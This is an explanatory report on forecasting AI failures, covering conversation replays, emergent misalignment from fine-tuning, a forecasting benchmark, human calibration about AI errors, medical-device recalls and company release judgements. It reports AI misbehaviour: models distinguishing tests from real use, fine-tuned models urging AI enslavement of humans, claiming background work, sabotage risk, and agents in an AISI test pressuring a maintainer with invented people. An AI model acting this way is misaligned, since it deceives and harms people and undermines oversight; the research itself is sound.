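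A fairer test of the simulation is whether it predicts the direction of a change in misbehavior. The team pooled three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the simulation with the company's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The existing test covers only forbidden content, where there were 13 large changes. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. Its one error was predicting a fall in sexual content for GPT-5.2, when the rate rose by two-thirds.

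The gap is probably real but a little smaller than it looks. Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were for extremist content, where every model had scored zero and the team counted a tie as wrong. Nine of the 13 changes come from the two older releases, which the team analysed after the outcomes were available. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

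### Where the errors came from

A replay can be inaccurate because the artificial setting differs from the real product, or because people ask the new model different things than they asked the old one. To separate these causes, the team first replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any gap had to come from the setting. The team then compared those replies with the ones GPT-5.4 gave when replaying its predecessor's conversations, which isolated the effect of the changed questions.

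The setting caused most of the largest errors. If the setting had been perfect, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that their reply-generating software differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. The explanation fits calculator hacking well, because calculator hacking involves misusing a browser and may easily depend on how the browser is connected.

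Changes in what users asked mattered less, but the models in the study were closely related. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, people will start kinds of conversations that aren't in the old records. The rate of misbehaviour also varied from week to week for the same model, often by more than it changed from one model to the next. Adjustments OpenAI made during that time may explain some of this variation. Because the rate varies, forecasters should specify which weeks their estimate of F covers.

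Replaying conversations is harder when the model works as an agent, because it may read files, run programs and send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the overseer wants to forecast. The team had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with coding agents. When the second model had no extra information, a judge comparing a real run with a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When it had access to the original run, the code as it was that day and a store of past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

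Models rarely recognise the replays as tests, which is a clear advantage over traditional tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. It labelled at least 99% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests as tests. A model that behaves well in a traditional test may therefore have recognised that it was being tested.

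The method's main limit is that it can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI expects it to measure behaviour only down to a rate of 1 in 200,000 messages, at which a model with a million daily uses would still fail five times a day. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kinds of misaligned behaviour at a rate above about 3 in 100,000, and their automated audit of the real conversations found none. That conclusion depends on the audit detecting anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence that it would comes from GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, where the audit would have caught the behaviour before release. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, which would bring the method closer to that of Jones and colleagues.

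### Public conversations in place of private ones

Auditors and regulators can't normally read a company's private conversations, but they could use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues found that estimates based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

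Sheahan and Carroll tested five OpenAI models on about 100,000 chats that were two to three years old and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. This is better than one might expect from chats that old. An outside auditor could use the forecasts to tell a fault that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but couldn't reliably tell whether a fault's rate had doubled or halved.

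Forecast errors for six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to work in the background, were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. A few very large errors probably account for much of this difference, since the average error across all the misalignment categories was 3.6. Old chats contain few long tasks, so they give a new model few chances to lie about such tasks.

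Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which makes some faults harder to spot. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. All these checks used OpenAI's models and chats from OpenAI's own product, so the method may work less well for other companies.

### Forecasting misbehaviour before training

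A company can replay conversations only after it has trained the model. An earlier forecast would let it change the training data first, but researchers have had trouble making one.

The best-known failure concerns *fine-tuning*, the extra training a developer gives a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues showed that a narrow fault in those examples can make a model misbehave broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with code that contained a security hole the reply didn't mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also said that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to people who had asked about something else. On selected questions unrelated to code, Betley and colleagues judged 20% of its answers misaligned, compared with 0% for the original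 GPT-4o.

Before publishing the emergent misalignment paper, the team asked researchers who didn't know the result to predict it, and the researchers did not expect it. Owain Evans, one of the paper's authors, called this "a little survey" in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. After publication, some people on Twitter called the result obvious. The blog post *on emergent misalignment* argues that most of them were misreporting what they had thought, and the survey supports that. The researchers surveyed were more like a company's advisers than the people who approve its systems.

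The survey can't show how often such specialists are wrong, because the team asked about this experiment after finding a surprising result. A fair test would include ordinary training runs with no strange results. Evans also gives an example from Anthropic, which trained some models for internal use to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that staff could measure the models' capabilities. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had not intended.

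Forecasting is difficult partly because small differences in the data matter so much. When Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but had the user ask for it for a computer security class, the broad misbehaviour disappeared from their main tests. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples, until the researchers found that the effect came largely from the length of the replies. The outcome is also hard to define. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour may be misaligned in entirely different ways, so an overseer could forecast the rate correctly and still prepare for the wrong problem.

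Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its scores on them afterwards.

### A benchmark for these forecasts

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) turned the problem into more than 5,000 scorable questions. Each question combines one of 17 models, one of 32 sets of training data and one of 16 faults, such as flattery or deception. The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the data will make the fault clearly more common. To find the answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions about each fault, with one misaligned option per question. In the final test, which used the five strongest models and data that the forecasters hadn't trained on, the fault became more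 common in about 22% of cases.

Their main measure of accuracy is *AUROC*, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the fault appeared than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC measures only how well a forecaster tells cases apart. Halving every probability would leave it unchanged, so the researchers also report Brier scores.

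Leading language models did poorly when the researchers simply showed them the data and asked for a probability. The 17 models they tested had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. When models forecast how training would affect them, their AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

The researchers' own method splits the question into four parts:

- how often this fault appeared after other training runs
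- how consistently the data pushes a model towards this fault, as judged by a language model that searches through the examples
- how strongly the data pushes towards whichever fault it encourages most
- how often the model already chose the misaligned answer before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression fitted to earlier training runs combines the four into one probability. It relies mostly on the general push towards misbehaviour rather than on the match between the data and the particular fault, as one would expect if training on insecure code can make a model praise dictators.

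| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Answering 22% every time | 0.5 | 0.172 |
| Inkling, an open model, without special training | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on earlier outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| The four signals combined by the formula | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Given the same information as the formula, GPT-5.6 Sol (fourth row) ranked the cases almost as well, but its probabilities were so far off that it got a worse Brier score than someone who answered 22% every time. That baseline is slightly generous, because nobody would have known the 22% beforehand. An overseer could use such a model to decide which training runs to inspect first, but shouldn't take its percentages at face value.

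Even the formula is not yet accurate enough to decide whether a training run should be approved. It was right 70% of the time on a version of the test in which the fault appeared in half the cases. Chen and colleagues didn't test human forecasters, so nobody knows whether an experienced safety researcher would do better after an afternoon reading the data. The benchmark also covers only fine-tuning on sets of about 1,000 examples, many of which the researchers had written or altered to cause problems. A company's real training data is much larger, and its faults are accidental.

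Multiple-choice answers also may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation. Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a real training dataset, then trained four models on the remaining data. On multiple-choice questions, these models mostly chose fewer misaligned answers than models trained on data cleaned in other ways. When the researchers tested GPT-4.1 in open-ended conversations, its misbehaviour score rose by 0.09 after training on the cleaned data and by 0.13 after training on the original data, a difference within the margin of error.

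## Predicting when an AI system in use will fail

A person overseeing an AI system has to forecast how likely each output is to be wrong, because they can't tell from the system's failure rate which outputs are wrong. For example, a radiologist who knows that a tool misses 5% of bleeds still has to decide whether to look harder at a particular scan. These forecasts help determine S, the share of failures that safeguards stop. Gaube and colleagues note that catching errors also depends on how detectable the errors are and what the overseer can do about them.

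Most of the evidence on how well people make such forecasts comes from ordinary users, recruited online to judge answers to exam questions.

### What one answer reveals about the next

Nobody can test a system on everything, so people generalise from what they have seen it do. This works fairly well for judging other people, since someone who can do calculus can nearly always add.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise about language models by collecting 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Each volunteer estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. In a statistical model fitted to the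 responses, the chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

People's revised expectations were often wrong. When Llama-2, an open model, correctly calculated an economic quantity, people became more confident that it would solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong. Vafa and colleagues also scored how well people's expectations matched the actual answers of eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569). When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for medical advice, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and the much weaker Alpaca scored highest (0.392).

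Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. A gap of 0.013 is weak evidence for that, because it comes from 500 pairs of questions and depends on the statistical model's estimates of what people would believe. The low scores for all eight models are more informative. Because the weights are so lopsided, the score nearly equals the average doubt people had about the answers that turned out wrong. A score near 0.38 means people gave those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them.

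One explanation, from Dreyfuss and Raux's *Human Learning about AI* (2024), is that people expect AI to struggle with the same problems people do. The study used 414 school maths problems, of which ChatGPT solved 82% and the average person 67%. How hard a problem was for people was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it. Yet for every ten-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, the 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results lowered their estimates by about 3 points, compared with 6.5 points among participants who predicted another person's results. Participants seem to have understood that human difficulty would predict ChatGPT's results less well than a person's, without realising that it would not predict them at all.

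In a second experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between a person and an AI system, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while the person was right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. At the end, 34% of those who had worked with a chatty, named AI chose it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those with a neutral "black box".

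Some of that 34% may not have been projecting human difficulty onto the AI. Someone who splits 30 easy problems evenly between the two sees only 15 results from each, and samples that small can easily hide a true gap of 12 points. But chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two presentations (p = 0.016).

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI model's.

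If people judge AI by human standards, a mistake that no person would make should damage their trust more than an understandable one. Dreyfuss and Raux found this with parents who read useless answers from a parenting chatbot. The parents' opinion of the chatbot fell 80% further when a reasonable person wouldn't have given the answer. But *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found hardly any such effect among 577 US adults who watched a tool draw diagrams. Errors on simple diagrams reduced what people would pay to use the tool by only about a cent more than errors on complicated ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The tasks ran in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of errors easy to see, and people may not mind odd mistakes if they can tell when to expect them.

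### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

The probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers give some indication of which answers are wrong, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of that information reaches users. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered the trivia questions.

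The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People managed 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. To see what this means for a supervisor, suppose that a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and that there is time to check 100. If confidence ratings follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong outputs, the supervisor would find roughly this many errors:

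| How the supervisor picks the 100 outputs | Errors found, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| At random | 5 |
| Least convincing to people (AUROC 0.59) | 8 |
| Lowest model confidence (AUROC 0.78) | 19 |

People also overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right. The experiment probably exaggerates the overestimate, because the researchers chose questions to cover every level of model confidence, and the models got only 50–63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that is right more often would overestimate accuracy on these questions, even if they judge that chatbot accurately in daily use.

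In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their confidence closely matched the certainty expressed in these phrases. It also rose with length, although the extra text didn't help them spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a statement of certainty alone, a difference that chance could explain.

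Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's real confidence. Among these, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since nobody used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The matched wording also didn't make people's own answers more accurate, presumably because they could see that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. This limitation may matter less to a supervisor who can pass a doubtful case to a specialist.

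Even when a model reports its confidence honestly, the report is only as informative as the confidence itself. For one way of measuring a model's uncertainty, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. In its worked example, withholding doubtful answers to reduce the error rate from 25% to 5% also discards more than half of the correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model it tested was overconfident when asked beforehand whether it could do a task. All of them stayed overconfident after repeated failures, though some, particularly Claude models, became much less so.

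### When failures are rare

The systems in these experiments failed often. A system good enough to release usually fails rarely, and then a supervisor's own experience with it can mislead. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed this effect of experience using simple gambles, without AI. Some people read the odds, while others learned them by drawing outcomes one at a time. Those who drew outcomes chose as though rare ones mattered less than their true odds warranted, partly because many had stopped drawing before seeing one.

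Suppose a tool is wrong 1% of the time and each supervisor has checked 50 outputs. About 61% will have seen no errors, 31% will have seen one, and 9% will have seen two or more. Most will therefore think the tool is better than it is, even though the error rates they observed average 1% across all supervisors. By the 3/n rule, 50 outputs without an error rule out only error rates above about 6%.

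Rare faults are also harder to notice when they appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same problem in radiologists and airport screeners, so training doesn't remove it. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* gives two likely reasons: people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare, and they stop looking sooner.

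People also miss rare cases when they know how often those cases occur. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the researchers had told the students so, the students still missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Majority votes of seven students missed slightly more, because when each voter misses more than half of the cancerous cells, adding voters makes the majority more likely to miss them.

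Some of this caution is reasonable. If only one cell in ten is cancerous, calling the unclear ones healthy keeps the total number of mistakes down. But this is a bad policy when a miss does far more damage than a false alarm, as in cancer screening and most supervision of AI.

These miss rates don't come from people checking an AI system's work, and they don't directly show that a long clean record makes a supervisor less vigilant. Older experiments on vigilance also suggest that people detect rare signals less often, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals were brief, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An AI system's report also stays on the screen until the supervisor moves on.

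If vigilance does fall, the supervisor may not find out. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes the point with simple algebra. If a system produces V outputs, a share p of them are wrong, and reviewers detect a share d of the errors, then:

**errors seen = V × p × d**

**errors missed = V × p × (1 − d)**

If a system produces 10,000 outputs a month and 200 are wrong, a supervisor who catches 60% of the errors sees 120 and puts the error rate at 1.2% instead of 2%. If the supervisor's attention slips and the catch rate falls to 30%, the supervisor sees only 60 errors. The error rate then appears to have halved to 0.6%, which seems to justify checking even less. Naito's argument is theoretical, with no data on how often this happens. An organisation could find out by having a second person recheck a random sample of the outputs the supervisor passed.

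### What feedback and practice change

Telling people a system's error rate helps less than one might hope. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants watched the diagram tool attempt ten tasks, guessed each time whether it would succeed, and then saw a summary of its errors. They then bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward for a successful diagram. Ignoring attitudes to risk, a tool that works 90% of the time is worth 45 cents, and one that works half the time is worth 25 cents.

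| Error rate shown | Value of one use | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 30% | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 50% | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Participants responded much too weakly to the tool's error rate, lowering their bids by 6 cents when its value fell by 20 cents. They valued the bad tool nearly correctly but greatly undervalued the good one. Some of that undervaluing was probably sensible, because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and might have written them badly.

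In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants work through ten items in each of three tasks with a simulated AI assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. After every item, participants saw the correct answer, which is about the best feedback a supervisor could hope for, and again estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next item right.

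Biswas and colleagues compared these revisions with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct size of a revision for a given starting belief. For each item, the rule gives:

**change in belief = (result − current belief) ÷ (n₀ + t)**

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and t is the number of results so far. n₀ measures how firmly the person held the starting belief, expressed as a number of imaginary past results. The researchers calculated n₀ by asking participants beforehand how one success or one failure would change their belief.

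Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required (0.52 of the correct step). For example, someone who starts at 70% with n₀ = 10 and then sees the assistant get three of ten grammar items right should drop to 50%. Half-sized steps leave them at 60%, twice the assistant's true accuracy. Because n₀ came from participants' own answers, they updated more slowly than they had said they would.

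People also carried their beliefs about the assistant from one task to the next. Those who ended one task 10 points more confident in it started the next about 3 points more confident. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, because a system that does well at one task may well be good at another. In this experiment, however, the carry-over misled people whenever the assistant did well on one task and badly on the next.

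Supervisors who correct an AI system may come to judge it too harshly. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Ragan, 2026) found in three experiments that giving a system feedback on objective matters could bias people against it. The bias didn't appear when the feedback was a matter of opinion.

Practice on a mix of cases with more faults looks more promising for detecting rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a test of seven remedies for missing rare targets, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but it also produced more false alarms.

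Epping and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a platform where people compete to label medical images. One in five of the unlabelled cells was cancerous. The researchers mixed in practice images with known answers, of which either 20% or 50% were cancerous. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images were cancerous, and also when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. A company could similarly plant known errors among the AI outputs its supervisors check, though it would have to accept some extra false alarms.

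Another approach is to teach people where a particular model fails. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 exam questions, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen became better at predicting its failures, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). But the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, they saw the same questions both times, and the study had no untaught comparison group.

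The lessons raised accuracy from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but lowered it from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied warnings where they didn't fit. Such lessons also go out of date. On a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five types that GPT-3.5 got wrong at least a third of the time, but GPT-4o did that badly on only one type. A supervisor relying on the GPT-3.5 list would have been wary of GPT-4o on at least four types of problem where the warning no longer held.

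## Approval decisions compared with what followed

An overseer who approves an AI system implicitly forecasts that the remaining risk is acceptable. Approvals have an advantage over the surveys and tournaments in earlier sections because they come from the people responsible. But approvers rarely state how much risk they expected, so researchers have to infer their forecasts from which systems they approved.

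### Recalls of AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised AI medical devices since 1995. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 of them to the agency's recall records in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had at least one recall, for a total of 182. More than half of the recalls involved errors in diagnosis or measurement.

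Recalls tended to come early. Of the 182, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about double the share for all devices that took the FDA's usual route to market. That share is somewhat inflated, because a device authorised in 2023 could only have had an early recall by the time of the study. Estimates that allow for this still put the risk of a first recall roughly twice as high in the first year as in each of the next two, with about 3.4% of devices recalled within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. An approver could use the 3.4% as a starting estimate of a new device's first-year recall risk.

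Devices without reported clinical testing did worse. Lee and colleagues put their odds of a recall at 2.8 times those of other devices, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.7. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar gap among 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall after a median of 458 days:

| Clinical study of the device's performance | Devices | Recalled |
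|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The gap shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, their model gives a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the plausible ranges overlap almost completely. These figures may understate the value of testing, because the model also adjusts for problems reported after approval. If weak testing lets through faults that later cause recalls, adjusting for those faults hides part of the effect. The statistical method is also designed to pull weak effects towards zero. A missing clinical study appears to be a warning sign, but the evidence doesn't show that it triples the risk.

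### What a recall says about the forecast

Most of these approvals didn't include a forecast that a recall would prove wrong, so a recall doesn't necessarily mean that the FDA forecast badly. Under the usual route, a manufacturer has to show only that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, as *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains. The reviewer is in effect assuming that a device similar to an accepted one will be about as safe. If both devices turn out to have the same fault, patients are worse off even though the reviewer judged the similarity correctly.

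Recalls also match reported problems poorly. Ren and colleagues searched an American database of incident reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries. They found nothing about 22 of the 43 recalled devices, and 56 of the 77 devices with reports had not been recalled. Among the recalled devices with reports, the most common problem was how people used the device, which may have little to do with the AI. Hardware also seems to matter, since devices that combined software with equipment had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone.

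Manufacturers fix some faults through ordinary software updates instead of recalls, and Lee and colleagues could count only the updates labeled as recalls. A manufacturer that monitors its product closely may also have more recalls than a careless one.

Even if every recall were due to a failure of the AI, a 6% recall rate wouldn't show that the reviewers forecast badly, because their approvals don't indicate how likely they thought a recall was. They would have been well calibrated if they had privately given each device a 6% chance of recall, but badly wrong if they had given it 0.1%.

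### Agreement on the EU's risk classes

The EU's AI Act sorts systems into classes of risk, largely by their intended use. It bans systems in the top class, such as those for social scoring, and puts heavy duties on those in the high-risk class. A class isn't a probability, but it determines how much scrutiny a system gets. It also allows a check that doesn't depend on waiting for harm, because when two assessors put the same system in different classes, usually at least one of them is wrong. (A few systems belong in two classes at once.)

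Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Tough Decisions?*, ran this check on a draft of the Act with 16 people, seven of whom had a legal background and nine a technical one. Each classified four systems unaided and four with a guide that asked a series of questions. Half of the eight systems were clear cases that the draft itself covered, such as a spam filter. The others were cases that legal scholars and other commentators had found difficult, such as software that detects a truck driver's tiredness and plays a sound to keep the driver going. Hanif and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect):

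| | Without the guide | With the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class, clear cases | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Agreement, clear cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Agreement, difficult cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Without the guide, the 16 people gave 21 correct answers out of 32 on the clear cases (65.6%), so they got about a third wrong. With the guide, they gave 23 correct answers out of 32 (71.9%). A difference of two answers is weak evidence that the guide helped, especially since everyone used it second, after some practice. On the difficult cases, the guide may have reduced agreement, perhaps because each extra question gave people another chance to disagree.

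Cases that are hard to classify by risk are common. Hanif and colleagues cite a study by the German organisation appliedAI in which about 40% of companies' AI systems had no clear risk class under the draft EU AI Act. *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) reports full agreement on the risk level for only 48% of AI uses in phones and wearable devices.

People still have trouble classifying AI systems under the final text of the Act. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of one large industrial company classified AI systems with an online tool. These people are close to real overseers, since the first 11 brought real systems from their own work. Of the 67 who later used the tool alone, 21 had trouble with particular questions. Nine of those 21 named the same question, which asks whether other EU product laws require an outside body to check the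 system. Only half of those who had worked with researchers present felt confident using the tool by themselves.

Schnitzer and colleagues didn't measure whether people agreed, but they did observe several participants making the same mistake. When asked whether their system fell under a ban, these participants considered how somebody might misuse it, although the tool's question was about its intended use. Considering misuse is sensible when forecasting risk, but it led them to the wrong classification. A correct classification can therefore leave out the misuse that an overseer most needs to think about.

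### What AI companies expected of their own models

In February 2025, OpenAI warned in the system card for its research agent Deep Research that its models were close to being able to help beginners create known biological threats. In June it said it expected upcoming models to reach the "High" level for biology in its safety framework. In July it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High.

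OpenAI's forecast that it would treat a model as High came true, and it was useful to approvers because it gave the company time to build safeguards. It was also better than the outside forecasters' 30% for the year. But OpenAI could see its unreleased models, and it made the decision it was forecasting. When it applied the rating, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm, so the forecast about beginners remained unresolved.

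Anthropic faced a similar choice in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In one of its trials, people using Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but the margin was narrow and the trial was small. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out the danger and turned on the protections as a precaution.

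The closest later evidence is Active Site's laboratory trial, in which beginners with the leading models of mid-2025 did no better on the core tasks than beginners without them. This suggests that both companies acted before their models gave beginners much practical help. It doesn't show that they judged badly, because the trial couldn't exclude a ratio as high as 2.6 between the two groups' results, and it tested laboratory work rather than planning. Anthropic had also claimed only that it couldn't rule out the danger, which was still more or less true after the trial.

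Companies also make judgements too vague to compare with outcomes. Anthropic described the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage people's work, and so contribute to a later catastrophe, as "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) provided an outside check on that judgement, which most approvals don't get. But the phrase could mean a chance of one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

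### The staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic's automated tests could no longer show whether a model had reached another of its thresholds, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the tests. According to the model's system card, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting tools.

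Unlike most release judgements, this forecast had a deadline, and it was probably right, though the evidence is indirect. In November 2026, Hong found that even Claude Fable 5.2, a much stronger model, did not meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on any task, although Epoch AI's work differs from Anthropic's. The employees' known bias also supports the forecast, because people who use AI tools tend to overestimate how much they gain from them and so would be expected to say "yes" too early rather than too late.

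The survey is still weak evidence for a decision this large. The sixteen colleagues use the same tools, talk to one another and work for the same employer, so they may share the same mistake. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, their 16 opinions would carry about as much information as two independent ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) mentions staff surveys as one way to assemble a safety assessment, and argues that such assessments can become badly overconfident when people treat related evidence as independent. A "yes" would also have obliged the company to meet a stricter standard, which gave everyone involved a reason to prefer "no", though there is no evidence that this changed anyone's answer. Anthropic published a separate report on the model's risk of sabotage, so the release didn't depend on the survey alone.

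### Acting on a danger that nobody can rule out

The precautions for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent show how an approver can decide well with a poor forecast. Suppose that safeguards cost K, that the harm would cost L, and that the safeguards would prevent a share S of it. If p is the probability of the harm without safeguards, they are worth having when:

**p > K ÷ (L × S)**

In an invented example, safeguards cost $10 million a year and would prevent 90% of a harm that would cost $1 billion. They are worth having if the yearly probability of the harm is above about 1.1%, so an adviser who says 3% and one who says 60% should both recommend them. Forecasts for this decision only need to be accurate enough to show whether the probability is above or below 1.1%.

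The rule works best when safeguards have few drawbacks, but they always have some. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an Anthropic filter system similar to the one the company later used for Opus 4. The filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and led to refusals of an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. At a million ordinary requests a day, that is 3,800 more refusals, some of them presumably to biologists with legitimate questions.

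Precaution also makes it harder to learn whether the danger was real. And the approver still has to forecast S, which may be no easier than making the forecast about beginners.

When the next step is to withhold a model altogether, K is so large that "we can't rule it out" is no longer an easy reason to act. An approver then needs a much better estimate of p, just as the tests are running out. For Opus 4.6, extra precautions could only partly reduce Anthropic's need for a better estimate, and it asked 16 people.

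### The AI Security Institute's test in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to judge the risk of its own tests. In July 2026 it ran seven models through a hacking exercise 122 times, with internet access and with the developers' cyberattack filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

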